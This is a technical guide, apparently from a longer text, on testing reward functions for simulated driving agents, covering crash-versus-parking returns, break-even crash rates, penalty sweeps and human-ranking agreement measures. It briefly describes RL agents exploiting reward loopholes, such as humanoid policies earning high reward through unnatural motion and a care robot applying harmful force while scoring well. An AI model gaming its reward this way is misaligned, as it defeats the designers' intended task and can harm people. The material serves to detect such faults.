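A constraint fits best when the agent must not exceed a set crash rate and training includes enough crashes to estimate that rate. It is especially useful if the dense rewards are likely to change, because the designer doesn't have to recalculate the penalty. The designer should measure the crash rate of the final policy, since an average over training can hide policies that break the limit. If a simple rule, such as a cap on speed, can guarantee the requirement, Ramirez and colleagues recommend building the rule into the system instead of leaving it to training.

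A fixed penalty makes more sense when the designer can say how much reward a lower crash risk is worth, or what risk would justify cancelling a trip. It also suits tasks where the agent should keep reducing its risk whenever it can do so without giving up much reward. If a useful policy exists that never crashes, a fixed penalty is again suitable because any sufficiently large value will work.

A lexicographic objective, which puts safety before task reward, is reasonable if some of the safest policies also do the task, or if the designer can justify tolerating more risk than the minimum. Otherwise the agent will probably stay parked.

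## How can a designer test whether the weights express what was intended?

A designer can find many errors in a reward function with a few lines of arithmetic before training anything, whichever learning algorithm is used. Finding other errors requires solving a simplified version of the task, training several agents or replaying a planner's crashes.

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for reward functions. A reward function has a definite fault if it contains unsafe shaping, ranks outcomes in an order people would reject, implies the wrong tolerance for risk, or rewards a loophole that a trained agent has found. Missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task are only warning signs.

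### Writing out the whole task

To calculate a return, the designer needs the reward formula, the discount factor, the length of a time step and every condition that ends the episode. Published papers often omit some of these, so Knox and colleagues had to ask most authors for the missing details.

The conditions for ending an episode can matter more than the size of the penalty. In Sisask and colleagues' driving simulation, a collision with another vehicle ends an agent's episode only if the agent's collision weight is at least 0.5. At 10 m/s, raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.5 raises the penalty from 0.98 to 1, but it also ends the episode, so the agent loses every later reward. If twenty waypoints worth 0.25 each remain, the agent loses another 5.

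The designer should then mark each term as an outcome or as a method of achieving one. Of the 19 driving papers that Knox and colleagues surveyed, 13 clearly rewarded methods, such as overtaking, steering straight or staying near the centre of the lane, and another two arguably did. The developers of one racing agent reported that it missed the best line through the track partly because its reward kept it in the middle.

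Writing out the task exposes omissions, contradictions and unintended shaping. It does not show whether a genuine outcome has the right weight.

### Comparing a crash with a parked car

The next test checks whether completing the route has a higher return than staying parked, and whether staying parked has a higher return than crashing halfway. Knox and colleagues applied it to nine published reward functions. They ignored discounting, assumed competent driving up to the crash, and used a 1 km route where a paper gave too little information. The table shows six of the nine.

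| Task | Complete the route | Stay parked | Crash halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among pedestrians | −31 | −120 | −2,342 |
| Crossing an intersection | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 |
| Driving in a town, paid by distance | 1,003 | 0 | 501 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 1,225 | −50 | 601.5 |
| Driving on a highway | 1,358 | 0 | 674 |
| Driving in a town with a separate motion planner | 550 | −3,711 | 175 |

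(For the pedestrian task, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71. Its reward formula gives about −2,342, which also matches the paper's later calculations.)

Only the first two reward functions rank parking above crashing. The other seven, including the three not shown, rank crashing higher, though one was for a racing game, where road safety does not apply.

The table also helps locate each fault. In the third row, total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002, as much as the car earns for driving 0.02 millimetres. In the last row, the parked car loses reward every second for missing its target speed. The collision penalty is 50, but it would have to exceed about 3,936 for parking to score better than crashing.

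Parking must also score worse than completing the route. *DriveMind* (2025), a paper on training simulated cars with help from vision-language models, includes baseline agents that receive −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Parking and completing the route both return 0, and the trained baselines settled at speeds near zero. A designer could have predicted this by adding up the rewards for crashing, parking and completing the route.

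Comparing three trajectories is not enough if an episode continues after a crash. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, the main reward function gives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision, and the car can keep driving after it collides. A car that collides once gets a return of 0.25 if it then reaches the goal, which is better than parking, and −0.75 if it never does, which is worse.

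Knox and colleagues also suggest a useful comparison between a car that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. A reward for distance gives both the same expected return, but they would rather use the one that cancels. Comparisons like these detect gross errors in the sign and size of the weights, but only for trajectories the designer thought of.

### How many kilometres per crash?

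A reward function can rank success, parking and a crash in the right order and still lead the agent to take too much risk. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives an example with returns of 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so an agent that maximizes expected return would drive, although most people would stay at home.

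The three returns determine the break-even crash probability:

q = (G_success − G_parked) / (G_success − G_crash)

Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance that people can compare with real driving. At break-even, each crash comes with (1 − q)/q completed trips, and the crashed trip itself covers half the route. For a route of length L, the distance per crash is therefore

((1 − q)/q + 0.5) × L

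For the intersection task, q is 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%, and the route is about 20 metres long, which gives one crash every 0.11 km. For the pedestrian task, q is 3.8% and the route is 40 metres long, which gives one crash every 1.02 km. Under the other seven reward functions, driving earns more reward than parking even if every trip ends in a crash halfway along the route.

On the 100-step drive, the formula reduces to the distance covered in C steps. If each step covers 10 metres and the crash penalty is 200, driving is worthwhile for a vehicle that crashes every 2 km.

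#### The comparison with human drivers

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. Drivers aged 50 to 60 travel the furthest per collision, and those aged 16 and 17 the shortest distance. The researchers estimated the distance for a drunk teenager by dividing the teenage distance by 37, a published estimate of how much a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more multiplies crash risk. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, which is for the pedestrian task, the acceptable crash rate per kilometre is about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's estimated rate.

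These human figures are rough. Police reports omit many minor collisions, while a simulator may count every contact. The factor of 37 may not hold for teenagers, and ordinary roads are easier than a 40-metre map full of pedestrians. The car's figure is also sensitive to assumptions. If the pedestrian task's time limit were 240 seconds instead of 120, parking would lose twice as much reward and the distance would fall from 1.02 km to 0.42 km. But errors of this kind are unlikely to add up to a factor of 2,000.

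The ratio of 2,000 implies that the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km per crash and the sober one about 75,000 km. If each 10-metre step earns a reward of 1, the matching crash penalties on the 100-step drive are about 200,000 and 7.5 million.

Money offers a second check. If a completed trip is worth $20, each of its 100 steps is worth 20 cents, and a penalty of 200 prices a crash at $40. Knox and colleagues point out that the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020, which equals 58 million units of this reward. If one crash in 200 killed someone, the deaths alone would justify a penalty of 290,000. (The official figure values small reductions in risk, so it does not put a price on a certain death.)

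This test reveals a penalty that is far too small or too large. It covers only driving and parking, so it can miss a reward that favours reckless driving over careful driving.

### Solving a small version exactly

The designer can find behaviour that nobody thought to compare by building a small version of the task and calculating its best policy. Value iteration does this by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values stop changing. It involves no trial and error, so a bad result points to the reward rather than the training.

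In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues used this method to check reward functions written by 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning. The task, Hungry Thirsty, uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

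The researchers compared the best policy under each submitted reward with the best policy under a plain reward of 1 for every step without hunger. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards gave equally good results, but only 14 did when the food and water were in opposite corners.

One of the rewards that failed only in the harder layout gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither and −0.05 for being both. The best policy was to stay at the water and collect 0.5 per step. On a nine-step walk to the food, the agent would have about a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way. The safe reward for staying and the risk of leaving made the agent idle, as a large crash penalty can.

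Most participants (83%) rated how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up over an episode. A designer who gives a crash −10 because it is the worst event, and progress +1 because it is good, makes the same mistake.

Solving a small version of the task exactly will reveal any harmful policy that is optimal in that version. This method misses hazards that the designer left out to simplify the task, and it doesn't show which policy a learning algorithm will find in the full task.

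### Sweeping the penalty

Once the designer can solve the small version, they can solve it for a range of crash penalties and record where the best policy changes. Varying the penalty by factors of ten is enough at first, with finer steps around each point where the policy changes.

A single sweep shows a range that works under one set of conditions. The table gives the switching points of the three-option drive under its original conditions and with other crash risks, routes and time steps.

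| Version of the drive | Fast to slow | Slow to parked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,171 | 79,960 |
| Crash risks doubled, as in rain | 1,060 | 39,960 |
| Route and crash risks both doubled | 2,120 | 79,920 |
| Route doubled, same risk per trip | 4,342 | 159,920 |
| Ten steps per second, still 1 per step | 21,711 | 799,600 |

Doubling the length of the route barely changes the switching points if the danger is spread evenly along it. If all the danger comes from one junction, doubling the length doubles both switching points, because more reward lies beyond the same risk.

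With a penalty of 3,000, the vehicle drives slowly on the original route but fast on the long route with a single junction. With a penalty of 50,000, it doesn't set out in the rain. If the designer wants slow driving in the first four versions, the penalty must lie between 4,342 and 39,960. A value near 13,000 is about three times the lower limit and a third of the upper one. The last row comes from a coding mistake, so the designer should correct the reward per step instead of choosing a penalty to suit it.

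Designers may not guess which hazards to include in their tests. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for informative test environments. In simulations with a known true reward, it recovered good rewards faster than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. One useful environment looked easy, with only two other vehicles on the road, but the car crashed there.

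A sweep with trained agents gives less clear results, because it mixes the effects of the reward with those of training. Hao raised the collision penalty for the robot arm from 0.2 to 5 and then 10, with ten training runs at each value. The arm's distance from the pillars improved only partly and unreliably, while an added penalty for coming close produced a safety margin in every run. In this version, the collision penalty applied only inside a pillar, so a path that just missed one was penalized no more than a path with plenty of room. A designer who wants a margin must therefore measure it in the sweep, along with collisions.

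### Logging the parts of the reward

Logging progress rewards and crash penalties separately shows how the agent trades one against the other, which the total return can hide. On the 100-step drive with a penalty of 200, a vehicle that completes 90% of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest has an expected return of 75, the same as one that never crashes and earns 0.75 per step. In separate logs, the first vehicle averages 95 for progress and −20 for crashes, and the second averages 75 and 0.

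The log should also include the raw number of crashes, which does not depend on the penalty, and the crash rates per drive started and per kilometre. The rate per episode is not enough, because a vehicle that crashes on 10% of its drives can halve its crashes per episode by staying parked in half of its episodes, without driving any better.

If a vehicle completes n independent trips without a crash, the designer can be about 95% confident that its crash rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trips without a crash.

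Knox recommends plotting the true return and the shaped return separately. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the agent is learning to collect shaping rewards in ways that hurt its performance on the task. The designer should also log rewards as the algorithm receives them, to catch any distortion from clipping or scaling.

Some automated systems use component logs to revise rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent with it and revises the function based on the results. One of these methods, Eureka, gives the language model statistics on how each reward component changed during training.

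The same paper shows that high rewards in the logs don't guarantee natural behavior. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, which comes with the task and was supposed to measure success. Two of the researchers watched the policies and judged all nine unnatural. They then wrote simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned similar rewards. Scoring a deliberately bad script takes no training, so a designer can do it alongside the comparison of crashing and parking.

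A designer can also miss problems when watching videos. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The researchers' ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on tabletop tasks, but only at 0.36 on the care tasks, where success depends on forces that a viewer can't see. For a vehicle, the equivalent measurements to log are impact speed, braking force and the smallest distance to other road users.

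A designer can use component logs to spot a term that dominates the return, a term that is always zero, or a crash rate that rises with the reward, but not to detect harm that nobody measures.

### Replaying crashes through a planner

A planner needs a separate test because its internal reward model may differ from the environment's reward. The designer takes a recorded crash, gives the planner's model the state from several steps earlier, and has it predict the return from the actions the vehicle took. The prediction should match the recorded return.

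Consider again the planner with a 10-step horizon and an obstacle 8 steps ahead. Driving on earns 1 per step, the crash penalty is 50, and there is no end-of-horizon value or discounting. The actual return is 8 − 50 = −42. Different wrong predictions point to different faults:

| Predicted return | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| −42 | None |
| −40 | The model keeps adding rewards after the crash |
| 8 | The penalty is missing |
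| 10 | Both are missing, or the model predicts no crash |

The designer can diagnose the last case by inspecting the predicted states. If the vehicle hits the obstacle in those states, the scoring is at fault. If the obstacle vanishes or the vehicle stops for no reason, the model of the road is wrong.

The designer should repeat the replay from further back. With the obstacle 12 steps ahead, the actual return is 12 − 50 = −38. The planner correctly predicts 10 for the steps within its horizon, so the end-of-horizon value should be −48. A value of 20 would predict normal driving beyond the horizon, although the recorded vehicle went on to crash. That would be right only if the value describes a better driver who could still stop.

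In a simulator, the designer can also return to the last state where braking would have worked and run the braking plan. The decision depends on the difference between the model's scores for braking and crashing, so the planner will still brake if the model overrates both plans by 20, but may not if it overrates only the crash. If the model scores braking higher but the planner still chose to crash, the planner's search failed to find the braking plan.

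The recordings should include the planner's own crashes. SAFER's risk predictor recognised most recorded collisions by other drivers but assigned low risk to nearly all the plans that led to SAFER's own collisions. The recordings should also include safe drives and near misses, because a model that predicts a crash everywhere would pass a test made only of crashes. Recordings cover only situations that have already occurred, so the designer should repeat the replay whenever the planner or its model changes.

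A designer can also test a new reward function on stored trajectories. CARD, another automated method covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, keeps trajectories from earlier rounds. Before training an agent with a proposed reward, it checks that the reward ranks the successful trajectories above the failed ones.

### Why tuning by watching one agent can mislead

Many designers choose weights by training an agent, watching it and changing whatever seems wrong. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done the same.

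The weights can end up suited to only one learning algorithm and its settings. Suppose a designer's software clips rewards to between −1 and 1. Raising the crash penalty from 10 to 1,000,000 then changes nothing, so the designer may keep the larger number. A colleague who trains with the same reward but no clipping could get a vehicle that never moves.

Booth and colleagues measured this kind of overfitting in Hungry Thirsty. They trained agents ten times with each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. When they compared rankings across four learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions,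 the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents were trained with it in 1,000 further runs at each of two discount factors. Out of a possible 400,000 steps, they averaged about 94,000 without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 12,600 at 0.99. A designer who had tested only one discount factor would have misjudged how well the reward function worked at the other.

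Overfitting, in the sense of faster or slower learning, explains only part of these results. A change of discount factor can also change which policy is best, and many of the 5,196 functions may not have expressed the task at all. The task also has no crashes. But the low correlations between algorithms suggest that the learning method matters a great deal, since they came from reward functions that did express the task in its easier layouts.

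The 30 participants showed a similar pattern. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward function needed to average only four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode to count as clearly better, but some differences were much larger. One participant abandoned a reward function that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm for one that scored about 1,000.

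Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases: tuning a separate shaping reward, and correcting the true reward after the designer learns something new from the agent's behaviour about what the task requires. Poor learning alone is not a reason to change the crash penalty.

Retraining with another algorithm, other settings and new random seeds detects overfitting to the original training setup. This is particularly important for learned rewards. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, 2023) reported that they can fail when a new agent trains on them from scratch. Retraining can still miss a loophole that none of the tested algorithms finds.

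### Measuring agreement with human rankings

Some measures give a reward function a single score. EPIC, for example, calculates the distance between two reward functions. It first removes differences that come from potential-based shaping, then calculates

√((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions. This can show whether a rewritten reward still matches an approved one. It can't assess the approved one, and it treats a constant added to every reward as harmless, which is wrong if a crash ends the episode.

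Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, avoid the need for a trusted reward by using human rankings. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares each pair of trajectories that a person has ranked with the order of the two returns:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order, and Q is the number in the opposite order. X is the number of pairs tied only in the returns, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

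Knox's example has four prospects to rank: success, parking, a crash and a gamble with a 10% crash risk. A person who would rather park than gamble disagrees with the ranking by return on one of the six pairs and agrees on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Including gambles in the comparisons matters for a crash penalty. On the 100-step drive, penalties of 60 and 1,000,000 both rank success above parking and parking above a halfway crash, so both score 1 on those three trajectories. If a person would park rather than accept a 10% risk of that crash, but would drive at a 0.1% risk, the penalty must be between 950 and 99,950.

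The coefficient counts every reversed pair equally, however serious the error. Twelve ranked trajectories form 66 pairs, and a reward that reverses only one of them scores 0.97, even if it ranks a crash above a parked car. The designer should therefore check which pairs are reversed as well as the score.

The 2025 paper proves that potential-based shaping and positive linear changes to the reward do not change the coefficient in tasks that never end, provided the compared trajectories share the same distribution of starting states. If a crash can end the task, subtracting 1 from the reward at each step may change the coefficient, which is useful because the best policy may have changed too.

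#### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. The practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time from the functions alone and 93% of the time with the coefficient, and they reported less mental effort with it. However, the researchers derived the ranking behind the coefficient from the same measure they used to judge the agents. The study shows that practitioners can use a reliable ranking, but it doesn't test how reliable human rankings are.

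*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder task that used real human judgements. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights in Lunar Lander's reward to match the preferences of one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of clips. Five saw only the returns of sample trajectories, and the other six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with weights from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other group.

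The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The task's original reward produced a landing on the pad every time. Participants who had the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average.

To automate the work, the researchers replaced the count of pairs with a smooth function that an algorithm can maximise, the average of

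y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, and α sets how sharply the function responds to their difference. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, the weights for collisions and overtaking were learned from 118 comparisons. Comparisons that favoured timid driving raised the collision penalty from the default of 0.5 to 2.4, and the trained cars collided less and finished further back. The weight on overtaking also fell to zero, so the larger penalty was not the only cause of the change in driving.

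A small set of comparisons may not be enough. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient reliably predicted which rewards would produce preferred agents only once the set reached a certain size. The paper's design runs collected at most 40 comparisons each. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories closely tracked scores from 1,200, but fully ranking 12 trajectories gives 66 comparisons, and that task is much simpler.

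Agreement measures detect conflicts between the reward and the recorded judgements. They miss situations absent from the trajectories, harm the judges could not see, and mistakes in the judgements.

### An order for the tests

A designer should run the quick tests before training an agent, because training is of little use if the reward function already scores a crash higher than staying parked.

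1. Write out the reward, discount factor, time step and every way the episode can end, including what the agent receives on the last step.
2. Mark each term as an outcome or a method. Remove the terms that reward methods, or keep them in a separate shaping reward.
3. Calculate the returns for success, parking and crashes at several points on the route. Add a crash followed by arrival if the episode can continue, and a few silly scripts. Correct any wrong order before going further.
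4. Decide what crash risk would justify cancelling a trip, and compare it with the break-even crash probability. Convert the result to kilometres per crash as a check.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the rewards as the learning algorithm will receive them, after clipping, scaling and discounting.
6. Solve a small version exactly and sweep the penalty. Repeat the sweep with other hazards, route lengths and time steps, and choose a penalty well inside the range that works in all of them.
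7. Compare the returns with human rankings that include gambles, and examine every reversed pair.
8. Train with at least two algorithms and several seeds, logging each component and the raw crash rate. If an agent behaves badly, compare its return with that of a competent policy to find out whether the reward or the training is at fault.
9. For a planner, replay crashes, near misses and safe drives, and compare the predicted returns with the recorded ones.
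10. Fix the weights, then measure the crash rate on routes and hazards that played no part in choosing them.
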